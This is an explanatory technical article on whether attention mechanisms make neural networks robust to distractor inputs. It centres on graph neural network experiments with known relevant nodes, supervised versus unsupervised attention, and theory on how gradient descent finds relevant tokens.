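# Learned attention and the robustness of neural networks to distractor inputs

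## What are attention and distractors, and why might attention help?

In machine learning, attention is a mechanism by which a neural network weights the parts of an input differently, using weights computed from the input itself. The parts may be words in a passage, regions of an image or nodes in a graph. Many inputs contain distractors, which are parts that are irrelevant to the correct answer but can change the output. A network with attention can in principle give distractors almost no weight, rather than mixing them in equally with everything else. Researchers have therefore long expected attention to make networks more robust, meaning that accuracy falls less when distractors appear. Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, describe attention as a filter for stimuli that are irrelevant to the task, and say that its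 main purpose on graphs is to avoid noisy parts.

Attention helps a network ignore distractors only if three separate conditions hold. Good attention weights must exist for the task, training must find them, and they must keep working when the test input differs from the training data. Questions about robustness are usually about this last condition.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Suppose an input has $n$ parts, described by vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. An attention layer computes a number $s_i$ for each part, its attention score. It then converts the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$ and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. The usual conversion is the softmax function:

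$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j)}$$

Softmax exponentiates each score, which makes every weight positive, then divides by the total, which makes the weights add to one. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. If a relevant part scores higher than a distractor by a score margin $m$, it receives $e^m$ times the distractor's weight. A distractor's weight can be very close to zero, but never exactly zero.

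Much of the controlled evidence on distractors comes from graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network updates each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and stacking layers brings in information from more distant nodes. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) gave graph convolution its standard form, in which the weights in this combination depend only on the graph's structure. Neighbour $j$ contributes to node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of connections, including one to itself. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest case, a plain average over the neighbours. Training can change how the network transforms the features, but not the weights given to neighbours. A misleading neighbour therefore gets the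 same weight as a helpful one with the same number of connections.

Graph attention learns those proportions, with one weight per edge. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which a small neural network scores each pair of node $i$ and neighbour $j$ from their transformed features. A softmax over the neighbours of $i$, including $i$ itself, turns the scores into weights, and the node's new features are the weighted sum. The same scoring network is used for every edge, so it also applies to graphs that were absent from training.

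Node attention instead assigns one weight per node when a network has to summarise a whole graph, for instance to classify a protein. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, compute the score in its simplest form as $s_i = x_i \cdot p$, where $p$ is a vector learned in training. One of their tasks is to count the green nodes in a graph, with red, green and blue coded as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Any $p$ that points along the green coordinate scores green nodes above the others, and a longer $p$ gives a larger margin.

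The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, applies attention between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, have the network compute three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$. The output is a weighted sum of the values, and for all tokens at once this reads

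$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradients are almost zero. Their model used $d_k = 64$, so dividing by 8 turns a gap of 24 between two dot products into a score margin of 3. The model also ran eight such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own weights. Token attention closely resembles graph attention on a graph in which every token neighbours every other. This is one reason to hope that lessons from small graphs carry over to language models, though this needs checking.

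### Kinds of distractor

On a graph, the most literal distractor is an extra node or edge. Structure noise consists of edges that join unrelated nodes or nodes of different classes. Feature noise is random error in the node features that makes classes hard to tell apart. Because the network computes attention scores from the features, attention could remove structure noise, but feature noise damages the information it would need to do so.

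A distractor may also have features that never occurred in training. For the green-counting task, Knyazev and colleagues built test graphs with new colours, made by mixing red, blue and a transparency channel. None of these colours contained green, so the correct count stayed the same. The new colours would not affect a network that had learned to score green high, but they might affect one that had learned to score red and blue low, even though the two rules agree on every training graph.

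In text and images, the distractor is usually an irrelevant passage or region. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds random documents, random chat history or "hard negatives" (texts that look useful for the question but do not help answer it) to a language model's input. For images, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, insert cues that are true and plausible but irrelevant to the question, and they require that the correct answer stay unchanged. They distinguish these cues from blur, noise and similar corruption, which make the relevant evidence harder to see. Attention has an obvious way to help with an irrelevant cue, but it is less clear how it could help when the whole image is blurred.

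Adversaries choose their distractors deliberately. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes an attack on a graph as a search for the change, within a budget, that raises the network's error most. Some attacks alter edges and features around one chosen node, while others poison the graph used for training. Results from such attacks concern the worst case, so we can infer little from them about ordinary clutter, even when it looks like an attack. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), for example, tests language models on documents with leftover editorial comments and copied conversations that resemble instructions. An attacker could plant the same kind of text, but here nobody is trying to mislead the model.

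For all of these kinds of distractor, it matters a great deal whether the network saw them during training. If it did, it had a chance to learn which parts of the input to discount. Early attention models for images worked under this easier condition. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) trained a network to read handwritten digits among fragments of other digits by taking a few small glimpses of each image. It misread 5.23% of test images, compared with 7.83% for a convolutional network of similar size. *DRAW* (2015) later took up the same task with a differentiable form of attention. Because the training and test images had the same kind of clutter, these results give no evidence about new kinds of distractor.

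Noise that appears only at test time is a harder problem. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic graph task in which each node has six features and the target is a weighted sum of them. Corrupting 30% of the training labels raised the mean squared error of a small graph convolution network only from 3.49 to 3.65. Shifting the test features by about five standard deviations and changing their spread raised its error from 2.77 to 691, and that of a small graph attention network from 2.54 to 805. The comparison is slightly unfair because wrong labels are not distractors, the label test did not include graph attention, and a shift of that size also moves the correct answers far outside the range seen in training. More importantly, all six features were relevant, so there was nothing for attention to discard. The experiment does show that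 attention does not always protect a network against feature shift, a difference between the feature distributions in training and at test time.

### The argument for robustness

The case for attention runs through four steps, each with an assumption that can fail.

The argument for attention begins with the claim that relevance can be read from a node's features. This is trivially true in the green-counting task. It is less clearly true when relevance depends on how nodes are connected. In a triangle-counting task, for example, a node's own features may not reveal whether it belongs to a triangle. Noise in the features also weakens the claim. In the model that Ma and colleagues analyse, each node's feature is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. If the standard deviation equals $\mu$, about 16% of nodes have the sign of the wrong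 class, and any score that relies on the sign will misjudge them.

Next, the scores have to reflect that relevance. The scoring function must be able to express the right rule, and training must also find it. A good $p$ clearly exists for the green nodes, but the usual training signal shows only whether the network's final count was right, not which nodes deserved weight.

If the scores are right, softmax takes weight away from the distractors. How much it takes depends on the margin and on the numbers involved. With $r$ relevant parts, $k$ distractors and the same margin $m$ throughout, the distractors' joint share is

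$$\frac{k}{k + r e^{m}}$$

In a graph with 4 relevant nodes and 16 irrelevant ones, plain averaging gives each node a weight of 0.05, so the distractors hold 80% of the total. Suppose instead that the relevant nodes score 3 and the others 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, the exponentials add up to $4 \times 20.1 + 16 = 96.3$. Each relevant node then receives a weight of about 0.21 and each distractor about 0.01, which reduces the distractors' joint share to about 17%. Reducing it to 1% would take a margin of about 6 between the two scores. This step relies on the margin being large enough for the number of distractors, because at a fixed margin their joint share rises as more are added (dilution).

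Suppose also that the relevant nodes carry the value +1, the distractors carry −1, and the network decides by the sign of the weighted sum. Averaging gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is the wrong answer, while attention gives about +0.67, which is the right one. But if the distractors score 3 higher than the relevant nodes, they take about 99% of the weight, and the network would do better without attention.

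The final step connects attention to unfamiliar inputs. Knyazev and colleagues argue that attention helps with larger or noisier graphs "by reducing them to better resemble certain inputs in the training set". Once the 16 distractors have lost most of their weight, the later layers receive something close to what the 4 relevant nodes would have produced alone, which they can already handle. This argument assumes that the scores still separate relevant from irrelevant on the new input, that the relevant parts themselves look as they did in training, and that the leftover weight does no harm. The last assumption can fail even when most of the weight is on the relevant nodes. If the distractors in the example carried the value −10 instead of −1, their 17% of the weight would be enough to turn the sum negative. Knyazev and colleagues avoid this by dropping every node whose weight falls below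 a threshold; in the example, any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.2 would remove exactly the 16 distractors. However, if graph layers have already mixed the distractors' features into their neighbours before node attention acts, reweighting the nodes cannot remove the distractor information already in the relevant ones.

### Measuring robustness and attention correctness

The basic measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy between a clean input and the same input with distractors. Papers report this drop either in points or as a percentage of the clean score, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Lost in the Noise*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 77.8 across the tasks without distractors and 48.0 with hard negatives, a fall of 29.8 points, or 38.3% of the clean score. The difference matters when models start from different levels, since a weak model has fewer points to lose. Sun and colleagues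 therefore also report relative robustness, which is perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and retention, which measures how many of the items a model got right on the clean input it still gets right with distractors. A single drop can also hide the point at which accuracy starts to fall. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) keeps a four-step deduction fixed while increasing the number of irrelevant rules to as many as 128, which gives a curve for each model.

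None of these numbers shows that attention is responsible. That would require a comparison with a matched model that has the same data, training and size but uses plain averaging or some other fixed pooling instead of attention. Good matches are uncommon. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the small graph attention network has about five times as many parameters as the small graph convolution network, and the large one about eight times as many, so a difference between them could come from size. Matching is even harder with transformers, because little of the architecture would remain without attention. Sun and colleagues compare pairs of models that share an architecture, but the models in each pair differ in whether they had extra training to reason, so the comparison isolates the effect of that training rather than the effect of attention.

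A separate quantity, attention correctness, is how well the weights rank relevant parts above irrelevant ones. Measuring it requires knowing which parts are relevant, so most measurements come from synthetic tasks. The standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant part has a higher weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Knyazev and colleagues preferred AUC to an earlier measure that could make attention look too good when all the weight was on one node or spread evenly over all of them. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same idea to edges, treating importance scores derived from graph attention as predictions of whether each edge belongs to a known explanation.

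AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can be high even when distractors receive most of the weight. In the 20-node example, a margin of 0.01 gives a perfect AUC of 1, yet the distractors still hold almost 80% of the weight. A single high-scoring distractor is more worrying. Suppose the four relevant nodes still score 3 and fifteen distractors score 0, but the sixteenth scores 6. The ranking is correct for 60 of the 64 pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant node, so the AUC is 0.94, even though that one distractor takes about 81% of the weight.

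AUC is also inflated when irrelevant parts greatly outnumber relevant ones. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, examined a tool that ranks edges by their importance to a trained graph network's prediction, on graphs where the relevant edges form small house-shaped patterns. For one type of node, the ROC AUC was 0.98, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the top-ranked edges are relevant, was 0.51. They also found that smaller pieces of the house, such as a triangle or a square, were often enough for the correct prediction. A network that puts its weight on the triangle alone would score lower on attention correctness, even when the triangle is enough to predict correctly.

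## What happened when attention was tested on graphs with known distractors?

Knyazev and colleagues built graph tasks where they knew which nodes mattered. They trained small networks on clean graphs, then tested them on graphs with many more distractors or with unfamiliar ones. Node attention that learned only from the task rarely helped and sometimes did a lot of harm. When they also told the network during training which nodes were relevant (supervised attention), accuracy on the hardest counting test was more than 60 points higher than without attention.

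### Tasks with known relevant nodes

COLORS is the green-counting task, set on random graphs. The edges don't affect the answer, but they still carry features from node to node. Ideal attention gives each green node a weight of $1/N_{green}$ and every other node zero. The networks trained on 500 graphs of 4 to 25 nodes. One test set has graphs in the same size range, and another has graphs of up to 200 nodes. The hardest set combines the larger size with the mixed colours described earlier, so nine colours can occur instead of three.

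In TRIANGLES, the network counts groups of three nodes that all connect to one another. A node's ideal weight is the number of triangles it belongs to, divided by the sum of that number over all nodes. The task was hard for graph networks, so the researchers gave each node its number of connections as a feature. The 30,000 training graphs again had at most 25 nodes, and the larger test graphs had up to 100.

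MNIST-75SP divides each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into at most 75 superpixels, which are small patches of similar pixels. Each superpixel becomes a node whose features are its intensity and position, and the edges depend on the distance between patches. Superpixels with non-zero intensity make up the digit, so they share the ideal attention weight equally and the blank background gets none. One test set adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the intensities. Another adds two colour channels and applies noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to all three. The noise turns the blank patches into distractors by giving them an intensity, but it also changes the patches that make up the digit, so this is partly a test of feature noise.

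The researchers compared a graph convolution network with two stronger networks. GIN (graph isomorphism network) adds up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them, which suits counting. ChebyGIN also combines features from nodes several steps away. For the colour and digit tasks, the researchers replaced ChebyGIN with ChebyNet, a simpler relative. All the networks had two or three layers. Those without attention summarised the graph by taking the sum or the maximum over all its nodes.

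Networks with unsupervised attention learned only from the final answer. Supervised attention added a loss that pulled the weights towards the ideal ones, and weakly supervised attention replaced the ideal weights with estimates from a network trained earlier. As an upper bound, the researchers also gave some networks the ideal weights directly. Results from those networks show whether good weights help, and results from the others show whether training finds them. The larger and noisier graphs appeared only at test time, so results on them show whether learned weights still work on graphs unlike those used in training.

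### Removing a node and shrinking its weight

Knyazev and colleagues use threshold pooling, which removes node $i$ from the graph unless its weight $\alpha_i$ exceeds a cut-off. Each remaining node passes on $\alpha_i x_i$. The method is a variant of top-k pooling, which keeps a fixed fraction of the nodes, chosen by highest score.

Keeping a fixed fraction of nodes works badly when graphs differ in size. If 4 of 25 nodes are green, keeping the top 16% can pick out exactly those four. In a graph of 200 nodes with 4 green ones, the same fraction keeps 32 nodes, at least 28 of them distractors. A cut-off on the attention weight adapts better. COLORS graphs have at most 10 green nodes, so under ideal attention every green node has a weight of at least 0.1, however large the graph. A cut-off of 0.05, which the researchers used with supervised attention, separates the green nodes from the rest.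 Learned weights are less reliable because dilution lowers them as the graph grows. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) therefore proposes multiplying the weights by the size of the graph.

Deleting a node differs from shrinking its features to zero, because the next layer adds a constant, called a bias, to every node that remains. A node with zero features can still produce an output that reaches its neighbours and enters the sum over the graph. Suppose that output is 0.05 per node. In a training graph with 21 distractors, it adds about 1 to the total, and the network can learn to allow for that. In a test graph with 196 distractors, it adds 9.8, which would make a count of 4 badly wrong.

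Counting tasks give another reason to delete nodes. Attention weights sum to one, so under ideal attention the weighted features of the green nodes sum to (0,1,0) whether there are 4 green nodes or 8. The later layers have to recover the count from something else, and the number of remaining nodes is an obvious source. Deletion can leave nodes isolated, but the researchers found that nearby nodes usually had similar weights, so deletion tended to keep or remove whole neighbourhoods.

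### Results on larger and noisier graphs

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs. All the attention results use threshold pooling. "Unseen colours" refers to the larger graphs with mixed colours. For GIN with weak supervision, the researchers did not report accuracy on these separate test sets.

| Attention | GIN, unseen colours | GIN, noisy digits | ChebyNet, unseen colours | ChebyNet, noisy digits | ChebyGIN, larger triangle graphs |
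|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 ± 11 | 55 ± 11 | 15 ± 7 | 80 ± 12 | 30 ± 1 |
| Unsupervised | 11 ± 6 | 51 ± 28 | 11 ± 6 | 80 ± 23 | 26 ± 2 |
| Weakly supervised | – | – | 73 ± 14 | 88.8 ± 4 | 30 ± 1 |
| Supervised | 89 ± 18 | 85 ± 1 | 75 ± 17 | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 48 ± 1 |
| Upper bound | 100 | 90.8 ± 1 | 100 | 94.8 ± 0.3 | 99.4 ± 1 |

These differences were small on colour graphs like those in training, where GIN scored 96% without attention, 94% with unsupervised attention and 100% with supervised attention. On larger graphs with the familiar colours, the scores were 71%, 13% and 96%. Unsupervised attention therefore failed even without new colours, and its 11% on the hardest set is close to guessing among the eleven possible answers. The new colours most affected the network without attention, which fell from 71% to 26%, while supervised attention lost only 7 points.

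The standard deviations are large, but they matter more for some comparisons than others. The colour results average 100 training runs, so the gap between 26% and 11% is much too big to be chance. The digit results may average as few as 10, so the difference between 55% and 51% means little. But the lower figure has a standard deviation of 28 points, which means the best and worst runs were more than 50 points apart. Someone who trained the network once with unsupervised attention could have ended up with a fairly robust model or a useless one. Supervision raised the average to 85% and reduced the standard deviation to 1 point.

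Attention also slightly lowered the accuracy of the stronger network, ChebyNet, on clean digits. ChebyNet scored 97.4% without attention, 95.4% with supervised attention, and 96.9% even with the ideal weights.

Triangle counting was harder to improve. Supervision raised ChebyGIN from 30% to 48% on the larger graphs, and weak supervision gave no gain. For GIN, supervised attention scored 22%, the same as no attention, although using the ideal weights raised the score to 85%. The network received these weights as targets in training but still could not identify which nodes belonged to triangles. The upper bound may be slightly too high, because the ideal weights contain information about the answer. A node in exactly one of $T$ triangles has a weight of $1/(3T)$, from which a network could in principle infer the count. Other methods can also improve results on larger graphs. *Graph Representation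 Learning with Individualization and Refinement* (2022) reports significant gains on the same test set with a method that distinguishes similar nodes.

Knyazev and colleagues also found that accuracy on COLORS rose steeply only as attention correctness came close to perfect. Even at an AUC of 99%, accuracy was well below its maximum. AUC is the share of pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant node that are ranked in the right order, and a graph with 4 green nodes and 196 others has 784 such pairs. If two distractors outrank all four green nodes, only 8 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is still about 99%. But any cut-off that keeps the green nodes also keeps those two distractors, so the network is likely to answer 6 instead of 4.

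With supervised top-k pooling, GIN ranked the nodes in COLORS almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.9%) but reached only 28% accuracy on unseen colours, compared with 89% for threshold pooling. Top-k pooling usually worked best when the fraction of nodes it kept was close to 1, so it deleted few nodes. Much of the benefit credited to supervised attention on this task therefore depends on how the network uses the attention weights.

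Unsupervised attention performed poorly with one notable exception. It reached 88.4 ± 10% accuracy on noisy digits when a small two-layer network, instead of a single vector, computed the scores. This was better than ChebyNet without attention and about equal to weak supervision. The same change did not help on unseen colours, where accuracy was 15 ± 5%. Most of the variation between runs came from the attention model's random starting values.

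### Collaboration networks and proteins

Knyazev and colleagues also tried three standard datasets for which nobody knows the ideal attention weights. COLLAB contains physicists' collaboration networks, and the task is to identify which of three fields the researcher works in. PROTEINS and D&D contain proteins, and the task is to classify them as enzymes or non-enzymes. The neural networks trained on small graphs, and the test sets included much larger ones. The table again gives accuracy in per cent.

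| Dataset | Nodes in training | Nodes in test | No attention | Unsupervised | Weakly supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 32–35 | 32–492 | 65.9 ± 3.4 | 65.7 ± 3.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 |
| PROTEINS | 4–25 | 6–620 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 75.6 ± 1.4 | 76.2 ± 0.7 |
| D&D, up to 200 nodes | 30–200 | 201–5,748 | 29.7 ± 4.9 | 51.9 ± 5.3 | 54.3 ± 5.0 |
| D&D, up to 300 nodes | 30–300 | 30–5,748 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 77.2 ± 2.9 | 78.4 ± 1.1 |

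Unsupervised attention did better on these datasets than on the synthetic tasks. It made no difference on COLLAB, but it raised accuracy by 1.2 points on PROTEINS and by 4.5 on one split of D&D. On the other split, where every test protein was larger than every training protein, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 51.9%.

That 22-point gain is real, but it only brought accuracy on large proteins roughly to chance, which is 50% because the task has two classes. Without attention, the network was wrong about these proteins far more often than random guessing would be. Something about size misled it, and attention removed much of that error without making the predictions useful.

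Weakly supervised attention beat unsupervised attention on all four splits, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the unsupervised result. A conference reviewer of the paper by Knyazev and colleagues raised this objection and worried that the general conclusions rested on too few models. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper made no comparison on the real datasets with GIN, which had done well on the synthetic tasks.

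### Limits of the comparison

The design's main strength is that it separates finding good attention weights from benefiting from them. On the colour and digit tasks, the same kind of network failed or succeeded on the same test graphs depending on how its attention was trained. This is good evidence that the failures came from training, not from a lack of useful weights.

The experiment is weaker as a comparison between attention and no attention, because only supervised attention was trained with labels showing which nodes mattered in each graph. A fairer control would use those labels for both networks, for example by training the one without attention to predict the relevant nodes as a side task. Some of the 63-point gain on unseen colours may come from the labels. The attention models for COLORS also trained for 300 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the others, although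 the researchers chose the shorter schedule because those networks converged faster.

The tasks also separate relevant nodes from distractors unusually sharply. A node is either green or not, and red nodes carry no information about the correct count. In a real protein, relevance is a matter of degree and may depend on combinations of nodes. The added noise was random, so the results give little indication of how these networks would handle an adversary's most damaging changes. The models also have only two or three layers and a single attention vector or small scoring network, so they differ greatly from a transformer that applies attention in every layer.

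### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly reused the datasets without repeating the comparison between supervised and unsupervised attention. *TUDataset* (2020), a public collection of graph benchmarks, includes COLORS and TRIANGLES, and *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) uses the superpixel digits to study shifts between training and test data. The library PyTorch Geometric includes a COLORS example, available in Debian as *colors_topk_pool.py*, with supervised attention and a cut-off of 0.05. The survey *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026) accurately summarises the original study as showing that attention can make graph networks more robust to larger and noisy graphs, but omits the conditions under which this happened.

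Later results on graph size are mixed. *Learning to Reweight for Graph Neural Network* (2023) trained on small graphs and tested on larger ones from the same three real datasets. SAGPool, which scores nodes using both their features and the graph's structure, beat plain graph convolution on all three, most of all on D&D (77.1% against 71.7%). TopKPool, the earlier top-k method, did worse than graph convolution on all three and lost 9 points on COLLAB. Learned node selection can therefore help or hurt on the same data, depending on how the network scores the nodes.

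Graph attention has an equally uneven record. *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs* (2024) compared common architectures and found that attention improved performance on shifted data. But *Going with the Flow* (2025), which trained networks to estimate each participant's influence in a cooperative game, found the opposite on unfamiliar graph sizes. A graph attention network had much larger errors there than two architectures without attention. It did worst when trained on graphs of 100 nodes and tested on graphs of 20. Attention is supposed to make large graphs resemble small ones, so failing on smaller graphs suggests that the network had learned something specific to the training size.

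Another test on the noisy digits produced much lower scores. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 12.7% for ordinary training and between 14.3% and 15.5% for graph attention and three pooling methods that learn which nodes to keep. All of these are only slightly better than guessing among ten digits. The networks and training set-up were different, so these scores do not refute the earlier ones, but they suggest that ChebyNet's 80% score without attention depended heavily on that particular network.

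Tests on attacked graphs also show no sign of a general benefit from learned attention. In *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025), a gradient-based attack on D&D graphs reduced accuracy from above 70% to 9.0% with SAGPool and 5.9% with top-k pooling, while summing and averaging ended at 6.7% and 12.6%. Under random changes, averaging scored 64.4%, slightly more than either learned method. *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (2024) recommends sampling nodes uniformly for node classification when edges are attacked, which is nearly the opposite of concentrating on a few high-scoring nodes.

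Attention does better in a setting closer to the original argument. In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, Brothers (2025) studies how to summarise a set of vectors when only some carry the needed information and the rest are distractors. Averaging, taking the maximum and reading a single summary token could all fail as the proportion of useful vectors changed. A form of attention pooling was more robust on a synthetic task that isolates this problem and on benchmarks in vision and reinforcement learning.

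The distractors in COLORS were all uninformative during training. Wu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which distractors predict the answer during training but not at test time. Each graph joins a small pattern, such as a house or a cycle, to a larger base, such as a tree or a wheel. Only the pattern determines the class, but in the most biased training set 90% of the graphs with a given pattern had the same base. At test time the pairing was random. Graph attention scored 33.5% and ordinary training 33.6%, about the same as guessing among three classes. Attention could have given the base little weight, but using the base improved predictions during training.

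A change in training helped without any labels for relevance. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) trains the network to assign each edge a probability of being kept, then drops edges at random using those probabilities. A penalty pulls the probabilities towards 0.7, so an edge's probability approaches 1 only if keeping the edge improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. With the same underlying network as Wu and colleagues, this method scored 53.1 ± 4.6% on the most biased version. On the superpixel digits, it ranked relevant parts above irrelevant ones with an AUC of 83% to 89% and a standard deviation across runs below 2 points. The unsupervised node attention of Knyazev and colleagues had reached 58% with GIN and 78% with ChebyNet, both with a standard deviation of 31 points.

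## Why does attention trained only on the task often select the wrong inputs?

Attention that learns only from the task gets no direct information about which inputs are relevant. Training changes the attention scores according to whether the final answer was right, and a network can often get the training answers right with poor scores. In the graph experiments of Knyazev and colleagues, success depended mainly on the attention model's random starting values. Theorists have nevertheless proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the relevant input in several simplified tasks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The proofs assume favourable starting points, and some also identify conditions under which training selects the wrong input.

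### Dependence on starting values

Knyazev and colleagues trained networks on COLORS from 100 random starting values of $p$, the vector that scores the nodes. They compared each start with the ideal direction, (0,1,0), using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. How close $p$ started to the ideal direction strongly affected how well the final attention ranked the nodes. Accuracy drops sharply once attention correctness falls even to 99%, so a fairly good ranking was not enough.

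They also trained GIN for 1,000 passes through the data to see whether its attention could recover from a bad start. The three starting directions had cosine similarities of −0.75, 0.75 and 1 with the ideal direction. Without supervision, only the network that started exactly in the ideal direction reached high accuracy, and the other two kept the wrong nodes. With supervised attention, all three reached perfect accuracy, and the starting direction affected only how long this took. When attention was perfect, the network's other parameters could recover from poor starting values, but the researchers never saw poorly initialised attention recover without supervision.

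The softmax gradient offers a likely explanation. If the output is $o = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i (x_i - o)$$

A change in a node's score affects the output in proportion to the node's current weight. If $p$ initially gives red nodes higher scores, a green node may have a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.05, which makes the training signal for its score roughly 50 times weaker. Threshold pooling worsens this because a deleted node's features no longer reach the later layers.

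Meanwhile, those later layers learn to work with whatever nodes remain. GIN with unsupervised attention averaged 94% accuracy on graphs like those in training, although its attention correctness averaged only 72% across the test sets. When most training answers are already right, the remaining error does little to correct the attention scores.

Good starts also become rarer as the number of features grows. The researchers made versions of COLORS with more colours, and counted a start as good if its cosine similarity to the ideal direction was above 0.5. A random direction qualifies 25% of the time in three dimensions, about 2% in 16 and about 0.2% in 30. A correct ranking is more likely to occur by chance, since it only requires the green entry of $p$ to be the largest, but that probability also falls, from 1/3 with three colours to 1/16 with sixteen. In the higher-dimensional experiments,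 attention correctness mostly ended up between 60% and 80%, where attention made little difference or did harm.

### Weak supervision by removing nodes

Outside synthetic tasks, researchers rarely know the ideal attention weights. Knyazev and colleagues noticed that a network without attention could often supply an estimate. They removed nodes one at a time from the input of a trained GIN without attention and measured how much its output changed. On COLORS, these changes ranked the nodes with an AUC of 99.2%, far better than the 72% for learned attention. This led to their weak-supervision procedure:

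1. Train a network B that has no attention, using only the correct answers to the task.
2. Give B a training graph and record its output $y$.
3. Remove node $i$, record the new output $y_i$, put the node back, and repeat for every other node.
4. Turn the changes into target weights that add to one:

$$\alpha_i^{WS} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

5. Train a new network A, with attention, on the same task. Add the penalty $\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \alpha_i^{WS} \log(\alpha_i^{WS}/\alpha_i)$, which is smallest when A's weights $\alpha_i$ match the targets. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

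Suppose a graph has 4 green nodes and 16 others, and B correctly outputs 4. Removing a green node lowers the output by 1, while removing any other node changes it by 0.05 because B is slightly imperfect. Dividing each change by their total, 4.8, gives each green node a target of about 0.21 and each distractor a target of about 0.01. The procedure needs one prediction for the full graph and one for each removed node, or 26 predictions for a graph of 25 nodes.

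The quality of the targets depends on what B has learned. Weakly supervised attention ranked nodes with an AUC of 99.9% on COLORS and 96.5% on the digits, and accuracy on both was close to that of full supervision. On TRIANGLES, removing nodes from a network without attention gave an AUC of only about 79%. Attention trained on those targets reached 88%, which was too low to improve accuracy on larger graphs.

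The formula can also set the wrong targets. It doesn't account for whether removing a node makes B's answer better or worse, so a distractor that misleads B can get a high target weight. If two nodes carry the same evidence, removing either one may change nothing, and both would get low targets even though B needs at least one of them. And if B relies on a feature that predicts the answer only in the training data, the procedure trains A to attend to that feature.

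### When gradient descent finds the relevant input

Most of the theory concerns networks with one attention layer, which are simple enough for exact analysis. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) considers inputs of $L$ tokens, each a vector of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Negative examples contain only noise. In positive examples, $R$ tokens at random positions also contain the same signal vector, with strength $\theta$. The task is to detect whether the signal is present.

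Averaging all the tokens multiplies the signal by $R/L$ but the noise by only $1/\sqrt{L}$. With $R$ fixed, a linear classifier that uses the average therefore needs $\theta$ to grow faster than $\sqrt{L}$ to make almost no errors on long inputs. Attention with the best possible parameters needs $\theta$ to be only slightly above $\sqrt{2\log L}$, which is about the largest value that noise alone reaches in the signal's direction among $L$ tokens. For 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt{L}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{2\log L}$ is about 4.3. This advantage depends on the normalisation in softmax. When Barnfield and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that weights each token separately, the requirement went back to $\sqrt{L}$.

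This shows that good attention weights exist, but training still has to find them. In the analysis, every parameter starts at zero, so attention begins as a plain average. The first gradient step changes the output weights, which pick up a faint trace of the signal from the averages. The second step uses that trace to adjust the query, the vector that scores the tokens. If there are many training examples for each feature dimension, the query then lies almost exactly along the line of the signal.

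However, the query can point the wrong way along that line, and attention then gives the signal tokens less weight than averaging would. Positive examples push the query towards the signal and negative examples push it away, so the result depends on the class balance, the signal strength and the learning rates. A large first step on the bias (a constant added to the output) prevents the problem when the network is trained with the common logistic loss and positive examples are a minority. Negative examples then push the query less because the network classifies them fairly confidently.

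*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a similar order of events over a longer training run. With one relevant token among 512, the error stayed flat at first, and the output weights began to learn before attention focused on that token.

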